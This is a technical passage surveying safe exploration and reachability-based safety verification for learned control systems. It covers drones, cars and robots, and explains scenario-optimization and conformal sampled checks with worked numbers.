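For linear systems, the pessimistic set can sometimes be computed exactly. *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2020) studies a case in which the engineer repeatedly chooses a starting state, runs the system for one step and measures the result. Each starting state must keep the next state within the limits under every linear model consistent with the measurements so far.

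Take a system with

$$x_1^+=a\,x_1+b\,x_2,\qquad x_2^+=0.5\,x_2,$$

where both variables must stay between −1 and 1. The engineer knows that $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 2, and their true values are 0.6 and 0.8. A start is safe if $|ax_1+bx_2|\le1$ for every permitted $a$ and $b$. The expression is linear in $a$ and $b$, so its extremes occur at the four combinations of their end values, and checking these four is enough. The safe starts cover 19% of the square.

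The start (0.5, 0) is among them, and the system moves from there to (0.3, 0), so $a$ is 0.6. The safe starts now cover 50% of the square. From (0, 0.5) the system moves to (0.4, 0.25), so $b$ is 0.8, and the share rises to 92%, which includes every start that is truly safe for one step. At each stage, the computed set contained every start that could be proved safe from the available knowledge, so any remaining conservativeness came only from missing data.

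Ahmadi and colleagues show that linear programming, a standard and fast kind of optimization, either finds a sequence of safe starting states from which the whole system can be learned or proves that none exists. For example, if $b$ had no upper limit, only starting states with $x_2=0$ would be safe, and $b$ can't be learned from those. For trajectories of two steps, the unknown coefficients multiply each other, and computing the exact safe set requires semidefinite programming, which takes more computation. Their method for nonlinear systems covers only one step.

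### Learning on the way to an uncertain state

SafeOpt can try any setting it chooses, and the linear method can start the system in any state, but a drone in flight can do neither. To measure air resistance at high speed, it has to reach that speed, and with an uncertain model it might end up in a different state. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that guarantees progress despite these limits.

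Their algorithm chooses a policy that keeps the drone within the constraints and returns it to a known safe set under every plausible model. Under at least one of these models, the policy must also take the drone to a state where the uncertainty is at least $\epsilon_d$. If the drone follows the policy and stays close to the path this model predicts, it reaches the uncertain state and measures there. If it ends up far from that path, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the measurements taken there are informative. In either case, the drone collects at least one measurement where the uncertainty was at least $\epsilon_c$, a smaller value than $\epsilon_d$.

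The two thresholds are related by

$$\epsilon_d=\epsilon_c+L_w\,(\epsilon_c+\bar\eta)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}(L+L_w)^k ,$$

where $H$ is the length of the plan, $\bar\eta$ the largest disturbance per step and $L_w$ the largest rate at which the model's uncertainty changes from state to state. This formula shows why noise leaves a residual gap. With $L=1$, $L_w=0.1$ and a disturbance of up to 0.01, $\epsilon_d$ cannot fall below 0.016 for a plan of ten steps or 0.16 for a plan of 30, however small $\epsilon_c$ is. When the drone drifts off course by no more than the disturbances could explain, it has no proof that it learned anything. Without disturbances, the engineer can make the gap as small as she likes.

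With probability at least $1-\delta$, the system stays within its constraints at all times without needing a reset. The algorithm stops after finitely many rounds, once no safe policy leads to a sufficiently uncertain state. By then it can certify essentially every policy that is truly safe with a small margin and reachable through a continuous series of safe policies. The upper bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than $1/\epsilon_c^2$, so halving $\epsilon_c$ raises it more than fourfold.

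Prajapat and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of measurements any algorithm needs in the worst case. To come within ε of the best performance with a squared-exponential kernel and $n$ state variables, an algorithm needs a number of measurements proportional to at least $(1/\epsilon^2)(\ln(B/\epsilon))^{n/2}$. Their algorithm needs at most about $(1/\epsilon^2)(\ln(1/\epsilon))^{2n}$. The two bounds differ only in their logarithmic factors, but the gap can be large. With $B=1$, ε at 0.01 and four state variables, the upper bound is about 9,500 times the lower bound.

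Most machines have a specific task, so they don't need an accurate model everywhere. The paper's second algorithm, SageDynX, therefore compares the best performance any plausible model allows with the performance it can already guarantee. It explores only while the difference is too large, and replans after each useful measurement without first returning to the safe set. To check a plan against all plausible models, the implementation simulates sampled functions, as in the paper on finite-sample reachability.

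The experiments used a simulated drone with six state variables and a simulated racing car with four, each with ten random seeds. Performance was measured as the accumulated difference from a controller that knew the true dynamics. SageDynX's total was about a tenth that of each of two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored for the first 500 steps (drone) or 1,000 steps (car) before attempting the task. Computing an input for the car took 32 milliseconds on average. The comparison is good evidence that a machine should explore with its task in mind. It is weaker evidence for the value of the safety proof, because it measures performance and both alternatives were simple.

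### Learning the outcome of a whole manoeuvre

In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) describe each manoeuvre by a few numbers, such as the directions in which a robot accelerates, and learn how these numbers affect where the robot is at each later time. Small errors don't compound because the method doesn't predict step by step. It runs each chosen manoeuvre many times and estimates the probability that the robot is in the safe region and the probability that it ends where it can be reset. A kernel method similar to a GP extends both estimates to untried manoeuvres, with error bounds. The method then chooses the most uncertain manoeuvre among those for which both probabilities are provably high enough.

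The safety probability applies to each moment separately, so with a permitted risk of 10%, more than 10% of runs may leave the safe region at some point.

The theorem also requires many repetitions. In an example for very smooth systems, Brogat-Motte and colleagues let the number of runs per manoeuvre grow with the cube of the number of manoeuvres, so, ignoring constants, 1,000 manoeuvres would need a billion runs each. In their experiment, they tested 1,000 manoeuvres on a simulated vehicle moving in two dimensions, with a zone of strong random disturbances, and estimated the probabilities from 200 runs. They also treated the factors in the error bounds as settings to tune.

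The results give an unusually direct measure of the cost of caution. Brogat-Motte and colleagues repeated the exploration with different permitted risks and then compared the predicted safety probabilities with the true ones for 1,000 random manoeuvres:

| Permitted risk | Mean squared error of the safety probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 |
| 30% | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.37 |
| no limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.70 is very large for a quantity between 0 and 1. The kernel method predicts a safety probability near zero wherever it has no data, so most of this error probably comes from safe manoeuvres that the algorithm never tried. The model is useless for those manoeuvres but not dangerous, because it underestimates their safety.

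### Learning behind a backup controller

A system can also learn safely with an arbitrary policy if a shield switches to a backup controller in time. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a linear backup controller and an invariant set, a region that the system never leaves under that controller. Before each action, the shield checks safety much as model predictive shielding does, but with a learned GP model. It allows the learned policy to act for one more step only if the backup controller could then, with high enough probability, bring the system into the invariant set within $N$ steps without breaking a constraint.

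The shield computes the uncertainty of its predictions with formulas instead of samples. As the GP becomes more accurate, the shield can allow more states far outside the invariant set, so it interferes less even though the backup controller and its region stay the same.

The theorem bounds the risk of a whole run by the sum of the risks at each step. If the permitted risk for a run of 1,000 steps is 1%, each check may fail with a probability of at most 0.001%. For a normally distributed error, this widens the interval from ±2.6 to ±4.4 standard deviations, a moderate increase for a guarantee over the whole run. The guarantee still depends on the GP's uncertainty estimates being correct. Goodall and Belardinelli report no constraint violations on a set of simulated control tasks.

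### Where exploration can begin

All these methods need something safe to start from, and some need much more than others:

| Method | What the engineer must have at the start |
|---|---|
| SafeOpt | One safe setting |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | One manoeuvre that is safe and ends where a reset is possible |
| Vignola and colleagues | A policy that meets the cost limit, with a margin, under every model allowed by the prior knowledge |
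| Goodall and Belardinelli | A linear backup controller and its invariant set |
| SageDynX | An invariant set in which the system can move between any two states under every plausible model, and an accurate model inside it |

The last three requirements are hard to meet for an unknown system. Goodall and Belardinelli compute the invariant set with a program that encloses reachable sets, and the program needs a model of the dynamics. For the pendulum in the finite-sample paper, Prajapat and colleagues designed the final safe region from 100 sampled models. This is a reasonable way to find a candidate region, but it doesn't prove that the region is safe for the infinitely many other models that fit the data.

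Starting from a safe policy also limits which policies an algorithm can find. A stunt rider approaching a ditch can stop in front of it or clear it at high speed, but at any speed in between the motorcycle lands in the ditch. An algorithm that starts with stopping and gradually expands its set of safe policies would have to pass through those speeds, so it never learns that the jump is possible. SageDynX and the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues therefore guarantee near-optimal performance only among policies connected to the safe starting policy. More data from safe runs would help only if it made the model accurate enough to prove the jump safe before anyone tried it.

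## 2021 to 2026: many state variables, learned value functions and sampled checks

Several of the exploration methods need an invariant set before they can start. HJ reachability can compute the largest such set for a nonlinear system, but its grid becomes impractical beyond about five state variables. To handle more variables, some researchers split the system into parts small enough for a grid. Others replace the grid with a neural network and then check the network by simulating a random sample of states. A sampled check scales to many more variables, but its guarantee doesn't cover every state in the set.

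### Splitting a quadrotor into three

Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, computed safe sets for a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. A single grid with 50 points per variable would have about $10^{17}$ points, and at their estimate of a millisecond per point, the computation would take three million years. But while a quadrotor stays nearly level, its motions in the two horizontal directions and the vertical direction do not affect one another. The model therefore splits into two systems with four variables each (position, velocity, tilt and tilt rate) and one with two (height and vertical speed). Together, their grids have about 12 million points.

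The constraints also have to split by coordinate. Walls, floor and ceiling limit each coordinate separately, so the quadrotor is safe exactly when all three subsystems are. A pillar in the middle of the room would break this separation. A quadrotor flying round it is clear of the pillar first in one direction and then in the other, and an analysis that treats the directions separately can't certify the switch. Wind that varies across the room also makes the analysis more conservative, because a subsystem with only one coordinate has to allow for the strongest wind over all values of the other two.

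Even after the split, recomputing the safe set took 3.1 hours on a laptop, which is too long for a quadrotor that has just encountered unexpected wind. Herbert and colleagues shortened this in two steps. A warm start begins with the previous value function instead of the standard $V_0=l$, and usually needs fewer passes. The final result is still safe, because after the first pass the function is nowhere above $l$, so every later pass stays at or below the corresponding pass of the standard computation. If the wind has weakened, the function may converge below the true $V$, making the safe set smaller than necessary.

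Warm starts cut the update to 22 minutes. Running first on a coarse grid and using the result as the warm start for the fine grid cut it to 2 minutes. In simulated flight, with the other programs also running, updates took 3.4 minutes on average, and the quadrotor had to stay in a smaller region during each one. In a test with two state variables, an update after a change of wind took 0.71 seconds instead of 2.43. The wind was now blowing upwards and helping the quadrotor stay off the floor, so after the update the filter let the quadrotor descend again.

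### A network in place of the grid

Most systems with many variables do not split this neatly. Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin's *DeepReach* (2020) represents the value function with a neural network instead. Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, describe the form it takes:

$$\tilde V(x,t)=l(x)+(T-t)\,O(x,t),$$

where $O$ is the network's output. At the final time $T$ the second term vanishes, so the condition $V(x,T)=l(x)$ holds exactly. For earlier times, training picks random states and times, inserts $\tilde V$ and its derivatives into the HJ equation, and adjusts the network to reduce the residual, the amount by which the equation fails to hold. Nobody has to supply correct values to learn from. The neurons use sine functions, whose derivatives are also smooth, because the equation depends on those derivatives.

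A network with three layers of 512 neurons has about half a million weights, whether the system has three variables or nine. The required size depends on how complicated the value function is rather than on the resolution of a grid.

The learned value function $\tilde V$ has no safety guarantee, because training only makes the residual small on average over the sampled points. Some error always remains, and it can go in either direction. Where $\tilde V$ is too high, the learned safe set includes states from which a crash is unavoidable. Such errors are more likely with long horizons, many variables, or kinks in the value function, for example where the best manoeuvre changes from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, attribute much of the error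 to the slopes $\nabla V$, which are hard for a network to represent in these cases.

### Moving the threshold

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, repair the learned set without knowing the true value function. The network implies a controller, which always applies the input that raises $\tilde V$ fastest. If a state really is safe, they reason, this controller should be able to keep it safe, and a simulation can test whether it does. Let $J(x)$ be the lowest value of $l$ in a simulated run from $x$. The repair looks for

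$$q=\max_x\{\tilde V(x,0): J(x)\le 0\},$$

the highest learned value of any state from which the simulated run fails. It then certifies only states with $\tilde V(x,0)>q$. None of them can fail under this controller, because $q$ is at least as high as the value of every state that does.

In the car example, suppose the brakes are known to deliver 8 m/s², so the true margin is $z-v^2/16$. A network overestimates this margin by 2 m at speeds near 20 m/s and is right elsewhere. At 20 m/s and a gap of 24 m, the network gives a margin of +1, but the car needs 25 m and crashes in simulation. The highest learned value among the failing states is 2, so $q$ is 2. At 20 m/s, the corrected set requires a gap of 25 m, the correct distance. At 10 m/s, it requires 8.25 m, although 6.25 m would be enough, because the same threshold applies to every state.

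Lin and Bansal saw the same effect with a car that had three state variables and had to avoid a circle. They deliberately stopped training after 8,000 rounds instead of 100,000. Most of the unsafe states had nearly the same heading, but the correction shrank the safe set at every heading. They then trained a second network to predict where the errors were, sorted the states into ten groups by predicted error, and gave each group its own threshold. This raised the certified volume by 35%.

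With full training, $q$ was −0.0016. The learned safe set had been slightly too conservative, so the correction enlarged it. For three cars that must not collide, a problem with nine state variables, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe set. This figure includes states that a better controller could have kept safe, because the simulation tests only the network's own controller.

### How many runs without a crash

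Finding $q$ exactly would require simulating every state. Lin and Bansal use scenario optimization, which replaces infinitely many constraints with those from a random sample. Here the constraints are that $q$ must be at least the learned value of each failing state. The procedure draws $N$ random states from the current safe set and simulates them. If any run fails, it raises $q$ to the highest learned value among the failures and repeats with $N$ new states from the smaller set. It stops when all $N$ runs succeed, which usually took three or four rounds.

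The last round is the actual evidence. If more than a share ε of the set were unsafe, the probability that $N$ independent draws all turned out safe would be less than $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. Keeping this below δ takes the same count as for sampled dynamics models, with ε in place of $p$:

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

For an unsafe share of at most 0.1% and a confidence of $1-10^{-6}$, this is $13.8155/0.0010005=13{,}808.6$, so 13,809 runs without a failure are enough. Other requirements give:

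| Largest unsafe share | Runs for confidence $1-10^{-6}$ | Runs for confidence $1-10^{-12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,375 | 2,750 |
| 0.1% | 13,809 | 27,618 |
| 0.01% | 138,149 | 276,297 |

Increasing confidence in a sampled check takes relatively few extra runs, because doubling the number of runs squares the probability of being misled. Ruling out a smaller unsafe share takes many more. The number of state variables does not appear in the formula, so sampled checks are attractive when a grid has become too large.

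Lin and Bansal use a simpler formula from the scenario literature, $N\ge(2/\varepsilon)(\ln(1/\delta)+1)$, which requires about twice as many runs as necessary when none fails. With ε at 0.1% and δ at $10^{-16}$, it requires 75,683 runs. Each extra round makes it more likely that an unsafe set passes by luck, but at that δ a few rounds make no practical difference. In four of their tests, including the nine-variable one and a six-variable rocket landing, they drew another million states from the certified set. Between 3 and 32 per million failed, far below the permitted 1,000.

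This procedure has to discard states until no failure is left in the sample, so a few badly learned states can cost a large part of the set. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If $k$ of $N$ runs fail, the unsafe share is at most ε with confidence $1-\delta$, provided that

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}\le\delta .$$

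With no failures, this reduces to the earlier formula. With ten failures in 13,809 runs, the limit at a confidence of $1-10^{-6}$ rises from 0.1% to about 0.25%, although the observed share is 0.07%. For the three cars, raising the permitted unsafe share 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%, increased the certified volume by 45%, from 0.56 to 0.81. Whether the larger set justifies the added risk depends on how serious a failure would be.

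### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, gives nearly the same check. In split conformal prediction, an engineer scores cases held out from training, for example by how far the learned value exceeds the lowest margin in each simulated run. She then uses one of the largest scores as her error bound.

Suppose that she has 99 scores and a new case comes from the same distribution. The new score is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so the probability that it exceeds the 95th smallest of her scores is at most 5%. The argument holds for any network, dynamics or error distribution, provided that all 100 cases are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely.

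The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 cases she might have drawn. With her particular set, the true coverage may well be 92% or 98%. To make a statement about that set, she also needs a confidence level, and the calculation becomes the binomial sum above. Lin and Bansal prove in the 2023 paper that split conformal prediction reduces to a scenario approach in general, not only for reachable sets, so a designer gains no extra protection by switching from one method to the other.

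### Systems known only from data or a simulator

The 2022 repair assumes that the equations of motion are known and no disturbance acts on the system. Wang, Borquez and Bansal (2024), in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics*, learn the dynamics with an ensemble of networks and let the opponent in the HJ game choose any model error within a fixed multiple of the spread of the networks' predictions. Their bound on the error depends on the input as well as the state. If a car's braking force is uncertain by 20%, for example, the error can reach 1.6 m/s² at full braking but is zero while the car coasts. A bound that ignored the input would have to allow for an error of 1.6 m/s² even while coasting.

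The solution to the resulting game sets each component of the input to one of its limits if that helps under every permitted error, and to zero if the helpful direction depends on the error. Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum and a small wheeled robot. The proof holds if the true error is within the bound at every state. However, they call the ensemble's spread a heuristic measure, so the guarantee can still fail when the networks agree but are all wrong.

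Chilakamarri and colleagues treat systems for which the engineer has a simulator but no equations. The HJ equation needs the largest value of $\nabla V\cdot f(x,u)$ over all inputs. To estimate it, they run the simulator for a tiny time step $\Delta$ with up to 10,000 random inputs and take the largest value of $\nabla V\cdot(x_{\text{next}}-x)/\Delta$. They train a second network to predict these maxima, and *DeepReach* then uses the predictions to solve the equation.

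A faster variant tries only the extreme inputs, such as full braking with full steering. For a car that may skid, this misses the best input, because that combination makes the car slide. Leaving out good inputs can only lower $V$, so the resulting error is conservative.

They compared both with three other methods on a skidding car with six variables and on a simulated four-legged robot whose state they compressed to eight variables. They ran the same conformal check on every method, once for an unsafe share of 1% and once for 0.1%. The table gives the share of states each method had to class as unsafe, so lower is better.

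| Method | Car: 1% | Car: 0.1% | Car: time | Robot: 1% | Robot: 0.1% | Robot: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random inputs, learned maximum | 3.5% | 4.3% | 1.5 h | 6.9% | 8.4% | 2.5 h |
| Extreme inputs only | 3.9% | 10.3% | 0.5 h | 17.0% | 34.0% | 2 h |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.0% | 7.4% | 7.8 h | 14.5% | 34.3% | 7 h |
| The same with discounting | 3.8% | 8.5% | 9.5 h | 12.3% | 30.8% | 7 h |
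| Ensemble with error bound | 5.6% | 5.6% | 2 h | 11.0% | 17.5% | 3 h |

These results separate the states lost to a method's caution from those lost to its learning errors. The ensemble, which uses the method of Wang and colleagues, lost more of the car's states than the best method at both the 1% and 0.1% levels, but it lost no more at the stricter 0.1% level than at 1%. The variant with extreme inputs lost few states at 1% but many at 0.1%, because a few large learning errors raised its threshold. In a test among obstacles, the robot found a gap when it used the best method's filter but took a detour when it used the ensemble's.

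All these percentages apply to the simulator, and those for the car cover only 1.5 seconds of driving. If the real robot slips where the simulated one does not, more simulated runs will not reveal it.

### Certificates for a whole neighbourhood

Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, keep the learned controller but do not rely on random samples. They want a system to reach a target without breaking a constraint on the way. Let $r$ be positive in the target and $c$ positive wherever the constraints hold. They score a run that arrives at time $t$ by

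$$\min\Big\{\gamma^t r(x_t),\ \min_{\tau\le t}\gamma^\tau c(x_\tau)\Big\},$$

with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Discounting changes the size of the score but never its sign, so in theory the positive scores still mark exactly the right states. If γ times the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is below 1, the resulting value function has no jumps, and a network learns it faster. A γ that is too small causes trouble in practice. At 0.95, a run of 30 steps keeps 21% of its score, but at 0.5 it keeps less than a billionth, and numerical errors can then turn a safe state into an apparently unsafe one.

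The certificate comes afterwards and does not trust the learned value. From a state $\bar x_0$, the method simulates the learned controller without disturbances and records the inputs. Any other start within a distance ρ, under any disturbance of at most $\bar d$, then stays within

$$L^t\rho+L_d\,\bar d\,(1+L+\dots+L^{t-1})$$

of the recorded path, where $L$ and $L_d$ limit how strongly the state and the disturbance affect the next state. If the path clears every constraint and enters the target with more than enough margin to absorb this distance, the whole neighbourhood is certain to be safe. The sum is the one that made SafeMPC's ellipsoids grow, so the test gets cautious over long horizons. A second version encloses the possible paths more tightly with second-order cone programs, a kind of convex optimization that computers solve quickly.

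Li and colleagues tested one drone overtaking another on the way through a gate (12 state variables) and a simulated car overtaking on a two-way road (10 variables). From random starts in the learned sets, 88.9% of drone runs and 99.2% of car runs succeeded. All runs from the certified sets succeeded. The team also flew real drones from 50 certified starts. They excluded a few flights that crashed because of weak batteries or motion-capture failures, and the rest succeeded. Excluding the crashes is reasonable when testing the theorem, which assumes working sensors, but they would count in an assessment of the drones' overall safety.

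Both versions run about ten times per second for a neighbourhood of radius 0.1, so a drone can check its surroundings in flight. Certifying a large region in advance takes much longer. Covering a 12-dimensional cube of side 1 with a regular pattern of balls of this radius requires about $10^{15}$ balls, and checking them all at ten per second would take more than three million years. The number of checks still grows exponentially with the number of variables, although the computation for each check grows only polynomially.

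### From nine variables to eighty

Later methods learn value functions for much larger systems. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) mentions neural barrier functions based on HJ reachability, which So and colleagues tested in 2024 on systems with up to 16 state variables. Feng and colleagues report accurate value functions for benchmark problems with up to 80 state variables.

The method of Feng and colleagues does not use the slopes of $V$. For each component of the input, it compares the learned values after a step at the upper limit and a step at the lower limit, and picks the better limit. For each component of the disturbance, it picks the worse one. The method learns backwards in time, in short windows. Once the network for the last window is accurate enough, they freeze it and use it as the end condition for the window before. Training gives extra weight to states that the network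 classifies as safe but from which a simulated run fails. They also trained a filter for a small race car directly on more than 16,000 sensor values, and it avoided collisions on a real car.

The 80-dimensional result has no proof, and checking it by sampling would need care. The simulated runs test the learned controller against a learned opponent. If the opponent plays badly, a run can end safely even though the worst disturbance would have caused a crash from the same state, so the check undercounts failures. In 2022, Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) proposes a Monte Carlo scheme for high-dimensional reachability problems that include a worst-case opponent.

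*ConDR* (2026) argues that threshold corrections inflate the unsafe set everywhere by the size of the worst error. It instead trains the network towards a subsolution, a function that may err only in the safe direction. For a car that can brake at 8 m/s², one example is the barrier certificate $z-v^2/10$, which is far below the true value at high speed but certifies only safe states. The method reportedly gives a tighter unsafe set and fewer collisions when its value function is used as a filter. Training does not guarantee that the learned function is a subsolution at every state, so this still has to be checked.

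### All but a small share of the states

HJ analysis on a grid aims to guarantee safety for every state in the safe set. The sampled check shows, with confidence $1-\delta$, that a state drawn at random from the set has at most probability ε of being unsafe, provided it is drawn from the same distribution as in the test. Lin and Bansal sample states uniformly by volume, which is not how a car encounters them.

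A least restrictive filter makes the mismatch worse, because its backup controller always takes over at the edge of the certified set, where errors are most likely to matter. If the set is a nine-dimensional ball, an outer layer with a thickness of 1% of the radius holds 8.6% of the volume. If up to 0.1% of the whole set is unsafe and all the unsafe states lie in that layer, up to 1.2% of the layer can be unsafe. At the 1.2% rate, a car has about a 70% chance of at least one failure in 100 takeovers, if the takeovers are independent. The chance could be higher for a driver who often reaches the same part of the edge.

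Small volumes are also misleading when there are many variables. A block that spans 46% of the range of each of nine variables takes up only 0.09% of the volume, so the check would accept a set containing such a block even if every state in the block were unsafe. With three cars, the block might contain the states in which all three approach the same junction, where a filter is needed.

The overall share of unsafe states can also hide a bad group, as the average over braking tests hid the results on the wet road. If all the failures occur in the 2% of states with an awkward heading, 5% of that group can be unsafe while the overall share is only 0.1%. The badly trained three-variable car had this problem. No sample can establish safety for each individual state, because it almost never contains the same state twice. That requires an assumption about how neighbouring states are related, such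 as the Lipschitz constants of Li and colleagues.

### Answers to the shift

The simplest answer is to run more simulations, since simulated crashes do no damage. Showing that at most one state in a million is unsafe takes 13.8 million successful runs, which is a lot of computing but feasible. Lin and Bansal measured rates of 3 to 32 per million, which suggests that the sets were much safer than guaranteed. This answer is convincing if the simulator is good, but it doesn't help with physical tests, where even 13,809 runs at a wall would be impractical.

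A robust version of the check allows for a limited shift. If no state is more than $R$ times as likely in use as in the test, the probability of an unsafe state in use is at most $R\varepsilon$. To guarantee 0.1% under a hundredfold shift, the engineer has to certify 0.001% in the test, which takes about 1.4 million runs. If she knows how much more likely each state is in use, she can weight the test cases accordingly and get a tighter bound. Neither version works for the takeovers, because they all occur on the edge, which has no volume, so no finite $R$ covers them. For these, she has to run the driver and filter together and sample the states at which the filter takes over. If she moves the threshold, those states change and she has to sample again.

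Checking groups separately, as Lin and Bansal did with ten groups to recover volume, also partly answers the objection about averages. Each group has its own limit on the unsafe share, so failures at a difficult heading are no longer averaged with results from easy ones. But the engineer has to think of the right groups or find them from data that already contain the failures.

Adaptive conformal methods do not assume a fixed data distribution. In a simple version, the error bound grows by 0.99 units each time the actual error exceeds it (a miss) and shrinks by 0.01 units otherwise. After $n$ predictions with $m$ misses, the bound has changed by $m-0.01n$ units. If it stays within a finite range, the share of misses must approach 1% as $n$ grows, however the controller or the weather changes the data. This is only a long-run average, so misses may still cluster, for example in the first minute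 of rain. The method also has to observe misses to adjust the bound, so it suits a limit on the error of predicted positions, where a miss may use up only part of the safety distance, but not a threshold that the engineer could correct only after a collision.
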